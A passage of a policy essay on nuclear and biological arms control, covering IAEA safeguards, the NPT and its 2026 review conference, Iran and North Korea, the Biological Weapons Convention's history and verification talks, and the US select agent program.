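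The agency plans inspections around what it calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use, and within three months if it is still in spent reactor fuel. Some physicists think these quantities are too high because a skilled designer would need less material.

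Accounting alone cannot meet these goals at the largest plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 percent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could disappear without the accounts revealing the loss. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras and continuous monitoring at such plants.

Even so, the IAEA can measure its work better than most agencies that guard against rare catastrophes, because its inspectors can count plutonium and report how much they have checked.

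Inspectors can count only what they know about. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors visited its main nuclear research center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They saw the buildings Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons program in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered the program only after Iraq had lost the war.

In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it also has to declare its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can sample surfaces and soil for traces of undeclared work.

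More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but the NPT doesn't require it. Brazil has refused to adopt it, partly because it sees no reason to accept further duties while the nuclear-weapon states neglect theirs. Iran applied the protocol for two periods without ratifying it and stopped in 2021. The agency therefore has the least information about hidden activities in some of the countries it most wants to inspect.

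### The extension of 1995

Almost every government has joined the NPT. The United Nations' summary of the latest review conference, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), counts 191 members, while Wan's *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 190. The difference is presumably North Korea, whose withdrawal some governments do not recognize. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined.

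Some of the states that joined the treaty later had given up weapons or programs. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling six bombs. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined after the Soviet Union broke up, and sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Argentina and Brazil, which had kept open the option of building nuclear weapons under military rule, joined in the 1990s under elected governments.

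When members met in 1995 to decide the treaty's future, the countries without nuclear weapons had more leverage than they have had since. More than a hundred governments favored an indefinite extension, enough for a majority, but the United States and its allies wanted to avoid a vote that would expose a large minority of dissenters. To get consensus, they attached commitments to the extension: members would finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996, start talks at once on a treaty to end the production of material for weapons, and pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" toward disarmament. A separate resolution, which mattered most to Arab governments, called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

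Diplomats finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Serious negotiations on weapons material have not begun, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect immediately, and the countries that granted it can't take it back except by leaving that treaty.

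The record on disarmament is better than critics sometimes admit. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. But the cuts have nearly stopped, and most of them came from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow.

At the 2026 conference, an early draft of the final document still included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. According to the UN summary, the last version did not include that principle.

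### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste from the separation, the government refused and, in March 1993, gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

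Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

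Material accounting worked in North Korea, where inspectors used chemical analysis to catch a false declaration within months of arriving. Other governments had more than a decade's warning but disagreed about how to respond. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994 but decided against it because war would probably follow. China did not want the North Korean state to collapse. No other member has withdrawn from the treaty, although people feared that many would. But the case shows that a poor and isolated government can leave and keep its weapons if it is willing to live with sanctions.

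### A treaty of protest

By 2010 many governments without nuclear weapons had concluded that the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states would never disarm if left to set the pace. They held conferences outside the NPT on what nuclear explosions do to people, then negotiated their own treaty at the United Nations. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans possessing, using, threatening to use, or hosting nuclear weapons, and has been in force since 2021.

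More than 70 countries have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations or has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. NATO members and other allies that rely on American nuclear weapons haven't joined either, although polls suggest that some of their citizens favor the ban more than their governments do. The treaty is better evidence about the legitimacy of non-proliferation rules than about disarmament. Its members objected to how the nuclear-weapon states had treated the NPT bargain, but they didn't leave the NPT, and the new treaty obliges them to keep their IAEA safeguards. They continued to accept the rule against acquiring nuclear weapons and tried to extend it to all countries.

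### The conference of 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, but BASIC notes that the United States did not reciprocate. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

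Members of the NPT met in New York that April for the treaty's review conference, which is held about every five years. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, wrote four drafts of a final document, which requires consensus. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the last draft ruled out Iran ever pursuing or obtaining nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on mentioning Iran, according to diplomats who did not want to be named. Iran refused to accept the mention and objected that Viet had dropped language condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus, and he did not put the draft forward.

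This was the third failure in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and Russia had objected in 2022 to language on the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes from this pattern that the conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes.

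Wan thinks the dispute over Iran distracted attention from a draft that was already deficient. The UN summary supports him. By the fourth version, Viet had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, the expansion of arsenals, and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Chatham House blames the five nuclear-weapon states, which resisted even mild requests for more transparency. Campaigners quoted by InDepthNews (2026) said the text read as if the nuclear-armed states had written it. Without the dispute over Iran, the conference might have produced a document, but it would have released the five from much of what they had promised.

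A failed conference changes nobody's legal duties, and members had also failed to agree in 1980, 1990 and 2005. Conferences can also succeed in tense periods. Chatham House notes that the 1985 conference reached consensus when arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to protect the treaty. In 2026, Russia and China opposed even an American proposal to salvage the section on improving the conferences. The American delegate said that members may have witnessed "the end of the relevancy" of the process. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to meet their obligations while they neglected their own.

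### Iran

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, under the shah, and the Islamic Republic stayed in the treaty after the 1979 revolution. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and years of sanctions led to a 2015 agreement that capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, enough for power reactors. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level usually used in weapons, while denying that it wanted a bomb.

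On 12 June 2025 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon followed (Murphy, 2026). Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the finding hardly caused it, but the timing led many Iranians to suspect a connection. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

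By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped throughout Iran. IAEA (2026) reported in June that inspectors had made one visit since the attack, to the Bushehr power reactor, and had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites. They visited Bushehr again in September but have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025.

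The missing material includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with the agency's estimate, reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), that the stock could be enough for up to ten weapons after further enrichment. The stock figure is for June 2025, and nobody outside Iran can say how much has survived or where it is. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan and still do not know exactly where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

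Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA wrote in November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. Libnanews rightly adds that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion.

Governments disagree about who is to blame. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued that Iran cannot suspend its obligations on its own. They also admitted that the IAEA's statute had required the Board to report Iran to the Security Council in June 2025, and that the Board had repeatedly delayed in the hope that Iran would cooperate. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 23 members voted in favor, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. It calls further penalties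 unlikely because Russia and China can block them with the veto, which Baruch had wanted to abolish for such cases.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, accuses the IAEA of double standards. *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (Republic World, 2026) reports that in late November he said the agency could not demand access to bombed facilities until it condemned the attacks on them. Another official has demanded a definitive end to the war first. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and its European partners accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

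Iran's complaint has some merit. Two nuclear-armed countries, one of them outside the NPT, bombed facilities that were under safeguards, while North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not been attacked. A government comparing the two cases might conclude that leaving early is safer. But Iran had also spent years refusing to answer inspectors' questions and producing uranium for which it had no obvious civilian use, and most treaty members have done neither.

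Iran was still a member of the treaty at the end of November 2026. Its legislators have registered ten proposals to withdraw, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. In Vesti Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*, the chairman of the parliament's security committee says that parliament could urgently pass a bill once the country's leadership decides to leave. The foreign ministry's spokesman replied that there was no such decision. If Iran left, the world would learn little during the notice period because inspectors are already shut out.

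### Governments and citizens

This record is evidence about what governments accept. Hardly any electorate has voted directly on the NPT or on safeguards. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1969 by 83 votes to 15, and the Japanese and West German parliaments argued over it for years, so voters in some countries had at least indirect control. Many other members joined under kings, generals or one-party states. Iranians didn't choose the treaty freely in 1970, and they will probably have little say in whether to leave it, since their elected parliament is waiting for an unelected leadership to decide.

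A change of regime offers a rough test of whether citizens would have agreed to the treaty. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all became more democratic around the time they joined, and no later government in these countries has tried to leave. Nelson Mandela's government helped arrange the 1995 extension. But India, a democracy, rejected the treaty from the start, and its 1998 nuclear tests were popular at home.

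South Korea has stayed in the treaty even though its voters seem to want the weapons it forbids. The country joined in 1975 under a dictator who was secretly pursuing a bomb, and it has been a democracy since the late 1980s. Surveys since 2022 have regularly found about 70 percent of respondents in favor of having nuclear weapons. By Levinson and Sachs's test, the rule looks genuinely entrenched, since it has outlasted a change in public preferences.

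But people who tell a pollster that they want the bomb may not want it enough to accept the losses it could bring. South Korea gets nearly a third of its electricity from nuclear reactors that run on imported uranium, its economy depends on exports, and it relies on American troops. In 2023 the United States promised to consult it more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. No party has won an election there on a promise to build nuclear weapons.

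### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 John F. Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its *Risky Business* suggests that 30 or 40 countries might otherwise have acquired nuclear weapons. But Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because the forecast may simply have been wrong.

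It is also hard to separate what the treaty did from the reasons countries had for joining it. Sweden had a serious weapons program in the 1950s and gave it up before the NPT entered into force, so its membership is weak evidence that the treaty worked. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by using countries' treaty commitments to estimate how willing each government already was to accept such limits. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their finding depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and a government's secret intentions may not show up in the other treaties it signs.

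Alliances explain several cases better than the treaty does. Taiwan and South Korea both worked on nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. They stopped because the United States, which protected them, threatened to withdraw its support. But American protection did not stop Britain or France, and Sweden gave up its program without a formal ally.

Cost and incompetence also matter. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans observed that bomb programs have become slower and failed more often since about 1970, even as the technology became better known. He blames political leaders who bullied their scientists and wrecked their own projects. Libya fits this account well. But the NPT and related export controls date from the same period, so they may explain part of the slowdown.

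Norms are the hardest cause to test, because governments that give up weapons for money or protection also like to say they did it on principle. Ukraine in the early 1990s is probably the best example. Some of its leaders wanted to keep the Soviet missiles, but the new country needed Western recognition and did not want to become an outcast. Political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the treaty made the difference, since in the 1960s a bomb would have brought Ukraine prestige. Ukraine also received money, reactor fuel and assurances about its borders. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 and again in 2022, so another government in Ukraine's position would probably ask for more today.

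These explanations overlap. The United States could press Taiwan partly because inspectors had noticed irregularities there, and sanctions on Iran had a legal basis because Iran had signed the treaty. The treaty seems to work mainly by warning other countries and giving them grounds to act, so it depends on a powerful country being willing to act. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, or about a thousand significant quantities, and it has the engineers and money for a weapons program. Safeguards could not physically stop Japan from using that plutonium, but inspectors would aim to notice within about a month.

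## The Biological Weapons Convention without inspections

International inspectors can at least count the plutonium that governments declare, but nobody does a similar job for germs. The Biological Weapons Convention has a permanent staff of about four people in Geneva, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as "heavily under-resourced". Yet hardly any government has criticized the ban itself, and even the one that broke it on the largest scale did not.

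### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its biological research to defense. The army had been developing these weapons since the Second World War. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He made neither decision conditional on what other countries did.

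Americans had mostly been arguing about chemical weapons. In 1967 more than 5,000 scientists petitioned Lyndon Johnson to stop using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve agent nearby, and the army at first denied responsibility. In February 1969 Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, saw a television report on chemical and biological weapons and realized he knew almost nothing about them, although Congress funded them. His questions helped expose an army plan to carry old chemical weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. That July, nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa. By November Congress had passed a law restricting the transport and open-air testing of such weapons.

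Nixon also had military reasons to give up biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind can carry them to the wrong people, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Field tests in the Pacific had suggested that biological weapons could still kill people over a large area. Some advisers saw this as another reason to give them up, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little to gain from developing a cheap substitute that poorer countries could copy. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made this argument to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to produce the weapons, but Nixon overruled them.

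In his statement, Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also hoped the American example would contribute to "an atmosphere of peace and understanding", a line the arms control blog The Trench quotes in *A very thin gruel, indeed*. The decision also helped him politically. Critics of the war were attacking him over tear gas and herbicides, and he kept both, along with most of the lethal chemical stockpile. His generals did not much value the weapons he gave up, so we can learn little from his decision about how a government would treat a limit on something it badly wanted.

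### A ban defined by purpose

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until March 1971, the Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time. It then dropped that condition, and negotiators finished the text that year.

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not mention use, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned, but members agreed in 1996 that the Convention forbids it too.

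The negotiators made purpose the test because people can use the same organism in weapons or in medicine. A company may need anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, and doctors inject botulinum toxin to relax muscles. A list of forbidden agents would have stopped such work and left out every organism that nobody had yet discovered or made. In August 2026 the chairman of the current talks on the Convention drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, which the 1972 wording already covers.

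The drawback is that nobody can measure purpose. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory can grow a small legal sample into a large stock and later destroy it. Tracking quantities, as is done for plutonium, would therefore prove little. A quantity that looks suspicious in a university may also be ordinary in a vaccine factory.

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. American officials accepted this arrangement partly because they had already decided to give up the weapons. The Soviet Union would probably have refused to admit inspectors.

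The US Senate delayed approving the Convention mainly because of a dispute over the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but not ratified. Leading senators wanted the administration to accept that the Protocol also covered tear gas and herbicides. Gerald Ford settled the dispute by renouncing most first uses of them in war, and the Senate approved both treaties unanimously in December 1974. Elected senators wanted stricter limits than the executive did, which is some evidence against the idea that majorities neglect rare dangers.

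### How widely governments accept the ban

The Biological Weapons Convention imposes the same prohibition on every member, with no exception for countries that had the weapons first. India, which rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, joined the Convention in 1974, as did Pakistan. Israel has never signed the Convention and Egypt has not ratified it, but no member has withdrawn.

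People's revulsion at the deliberate spread of disease also helps. The negotiators wrote in the preamble that using these weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and no government today claims a right to have them. Even officials who distrust international agreements praise this one. As US secretary of state, Rubio (2025) called the ban "a fundamental cornerstone of global peace and security" in *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*.

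Before 1972, revulsion at biological weapons had not stopped governments from developing or using them. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all developed biological weapons. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie thinks the Convention is a large part of why the weapons did not become widespread afterwards, as many commentators had feared they would. He may be right, but the military drawbacks that Nixon's advisers noticed would have put off other governments as well.

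Joining the Convention is also a weak sign of consent. A government that doesn't want biological weapons loses nothing by renouncing them, and one that does want them loses little, because nobody will inspect its laboratories. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to let inspectors in, so its membership is better evidence that it means to comply.

### The Soviet program and Sverdlovsk

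The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Convention and, with the United States and Britain, became one of its three depositaries. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders greatly expanded their biological weapons program. They put much of it in a new organization, Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. At its height, the whole program employed tens of thousands of people and was the largest of its kind in history.

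Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed that the Americans were hiding their program better. The United States had no agreed way to prove otherwise. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that someone at the CIA had disobeyed Nixon's order and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. The amount was tiny compared with Soviet production, but a suspicious Soviet official could have taken it as confirmation.

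An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. American intelligence officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and in March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet Union again blamed the meat. In 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present this account to scientists, some of whom, including Meselson, found it plausible.

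The truth came out because the Soviet Union collapsed and because two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that military research had caused the outbreak. He had been the region's Communist Party chief when it happened.

Meselson then led a team to the city to investigate. The team traced where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill and published its findings in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Farm animals had died in villages farther along the same line, and weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Investigators with a map and access to the families could probably have established this in 1979 if the Soviet government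 had let them in.

Soviet leaders evidently thought the ban mattered, since they went to great trouble to hide their violations. Because they denied having the weapons, they could not openly threaten anyone with them. But the ban did not stop them from making the weapons, and the people living downwind of the laboratory did not know enough to object.

Western citizens also learned little. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev but did not make it public, partly because they didn't want to weaken him or endanger other agreements.

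An innocent government also cannot clear itself. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined samples of the yellow spots and concluded that they were bee droppings. The US government never withdrew the charge. American officials were right about Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain, but the Convention gave other countries no reliable way to tell at the time.

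Yeltsin banned Russia's biological weapons program in 1992 and agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreigners. The United States says Russia still has an offensive program, and Russia denies it.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

After learning that the Soviet Union and Iraq had made biological weapons, members of the Convention tried to add a system of checks. Their negotiations began in January 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages.

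Under the draft, governments would have declared their biological defense programs and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organization would have visited some of these sites at random and sent people to clear up doubts about others. A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation, even at an undeclared site.

On 25 July 2001 the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that his government could not accept the draft and that further changes would not make it acceptable. The main American objection was that the checks would not catch cheaters. If inspectors visited 1,000 laboratories, only one of which was hiding weapons work, and wrongly suspected 2 percent of the innocent ones, they would raise about 20 false alarms and make at most one real discovery. A careful violator would also avoid declaring its weapons laboratory or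 clean it before the visit.

Supporters of the protocol replied that it would be worth having even if it did not catch every violator. Visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and a government that refused an investigation would draw suspicion. Sverdlovsk supports their argument, because a request to investigate the outbreak would have forced the Soviet Union either to let foreigners interview the families or to refuse publicly. But the American objection was sound for routine visits, since a few days in a declared vaccine plant would rarely reveal its owner's intentions.

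The United States also feared that inspectors would learn secrets from drug companies and from its own defensive research, possibly including which diseases American soldiers were not protected against. Supporters of inspections answered that the Chemical Weapons Convention already let inspectors into chemical plants while allowing owners to cover equipment or restrict access to sensitive rooms. American officials thought biological secrets were harder to protect because a single stolen sample of a company's microbe could be enough to copy its product.

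Another worry was that some developing countries would use the protocol to attack export controls, which they see as a way for rich countries to deny them technology. Tóth's draft left those controls in place but gave critics another forum for challenging them.

On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret projects on biological defense. In one, the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb to see how it worked. In another, the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. Officials said both projects were defensive and therefore legal. They may have been, but other governments would have had to take their word for it. American officials would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Iran if they had found such a bomb in a laboratory there.

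In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol, and the members suspended their conference for a year. The draft might have failed even without American opposition. Russia, China and Iran also had objections, and the American refusal meant they never had to say whether they would have signed. Congress never voted on the draft, and probably few American voters had heard of it.

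### Russia's accusations about Ukraine

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States had been funding biological weapons laboratories there. The US Defense Department had supported Ukrainian laboratories since 2005. It said the money was for detecting outbreaks and securing dangerous samples, some from Soviet times. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons program in Ukraine. She added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

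Russia then requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the Convention. Members had held only one before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop-eating insects from an airplane. They met in Geneva in August and September 2022. Russia presented documents about Ukrainian disease research and pointed to an American patent for a drone that releases mosquitoes. The United States and Ukraine answered its questions in detail, and many governments said the accusations were baseless. But the meeting reached no conclusions, because any conclusion required consensus, including Russia's agreement.

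In October, Russia became the first country to complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It asked the Council to set up a commission of investigation. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favor. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

Russia's evidence was weak, and the Council was probably right not to act on it. But the outcome would have been much the same had the accusation been true, because the accused government could have vetoed an investigation of itself. Russia could do the same if it were accused. The procedures allowed both sides to state their case, but left each government to believe whichever side it already trusted.

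In October 2026, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov was still demanding answers from the United States, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026). Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reported that Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, called that month for a review of the UN secretary-general's separate mechanism for investigating the use of chemical and biological weapons. The mechanism's main rules date from 1990, so some may well need updating. But it covers only alleged use, and the secretary-general can start an investigation without the Security Council's approval. Countries that want to keep it independent have reason to be careful about reopening the rules.

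### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would take the lead in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention. He promised an AI system for verification "that everyone can trust" (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2025). Fluegel (2025) called the declaration unexpected. The United States had resisted formal verification since 2001.

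In October the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it would apply modern tools to strengthen the Convention, and in December it held an event in Geneva to explain (*Modern Tools for Modern Threats*, 2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill out their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but The Trench points out that when he returned to verification in his last paragraph, he did not link it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the December negotiations.

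Some of DiNanno's suggestions could produce useful clues. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Software that compared trade records might detect similar purchases today. But the inspectors could also question Iraqi scientists and demand documents, because the Security Council had given them those powers after Iraq lost a war. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. An unexplained purchase is only a reason to investigate, and the Convention does not oblige any country to admit inspectors.

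It is also unclear who would run the system. Russia would be unlikely to accept an accusation from American software, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese system. At the event, a representative of a nongovernmental organization asked how officials would stop confidence in AI-assisted verification from eroding. The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped the question.

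### The talks that end in December 2026

In 2022 members of the Convention agreed to discuss verification again and created the working group that is due to report to the 2027 review conference. The group missed its first target in December 2025, when it could not agree on a final report. Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day. Another session in February 2026 also ended without a final report, although CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) noted "modest progress" on the session's last day.

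The draft report would set up another working group to develop measures on compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones, but it would not create an inspectorate. It would also establish one body to advise members on science and another to help them cooperate on peaceful uses of biology.

Delegates met again from 17 to 21 August 2026. They marked text green once they had formally agreed on it and yellow if they had agreed only in informal talks. On the first morning, the chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, sought formal agreement on the yellow passages, but several delegations objected to wording they had already accepted in private. He adjourned early and told everyone to go home and "think about if they want to be serious". By the end of the week, 93.5 percent of the text was green or yellow. That figure overstates the progress, because no delegation has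 to honor its agreement on any paragraph unless the group adopts the whole report.

The remaining disputes are old. American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports a deep division over transfer controls between governments that want easier access to biological technology and those that want to keep the right to refuse exports. Guthrie writes in CBW Events that the great majority of delegations support the general direction of the draft and that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Russia nevertheless says it wants more than the draft offers. In September its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Interfax (2026).

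Every decision requires consensus, so any government can keep inspections out of the Convention even if nearly all the others want them. The majority could adopt an amendment that bound only themselves, but a verification system without Russia or the United States would not cover the places other governments most want to check.

The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately discussed moving part of the work to the Geneva Protocol, which covers only the use of biological weapons. The members' annual meeting begins three days after the session ends and will set the dates for the 2027 conference. Meyer wants that conference to put any agreed decisions into effect immediately, because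 the next one is not due until 2032.

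## Select agents in audits, incident reports and prosecutions

The United States inspects its own laboratories that hold select agents, although nobody inspects laboratories worldwide for biological weapons. Auditors have also reviewed the inspectors' work. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Historical Program Reviews & Reports* lists 17 reports on the program and its laboratories by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general of the two departments in charge.

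### How the program grew

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail. Owning plague was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the way he had ordered it. In April 1996 Congress told the health secretary to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The secretary gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which began registering laboratories that shipped or received the listed agents. Laboratories that stored an agent such as anthrax without transferring it still did not have to report it.

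In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. That October, the USA PATRIOT Act barred felons, users of illegal drugs and some other groups from having select agents. In June 2002 the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act extended the select agent program to everyone who possessed or used the agents. It also gave the Department of Agriculture similar powers over threats to animals and plants. Both houses of Congress passed the 2002 act almost unanimously.

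This history fits Nick Bostrom's worry about warnings, since Congress twice waited for a shock. But after each one, the majority asked for stricter rules within months.

The new rules might not have stopped the attack that prompted them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher with lawful access to anthrax at an army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. In 2010 Barack Obama ordered the two departments to rank the agents by risk. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, have had to meet extra security standards and keep assessing whether their staff are reliable.

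### How it works

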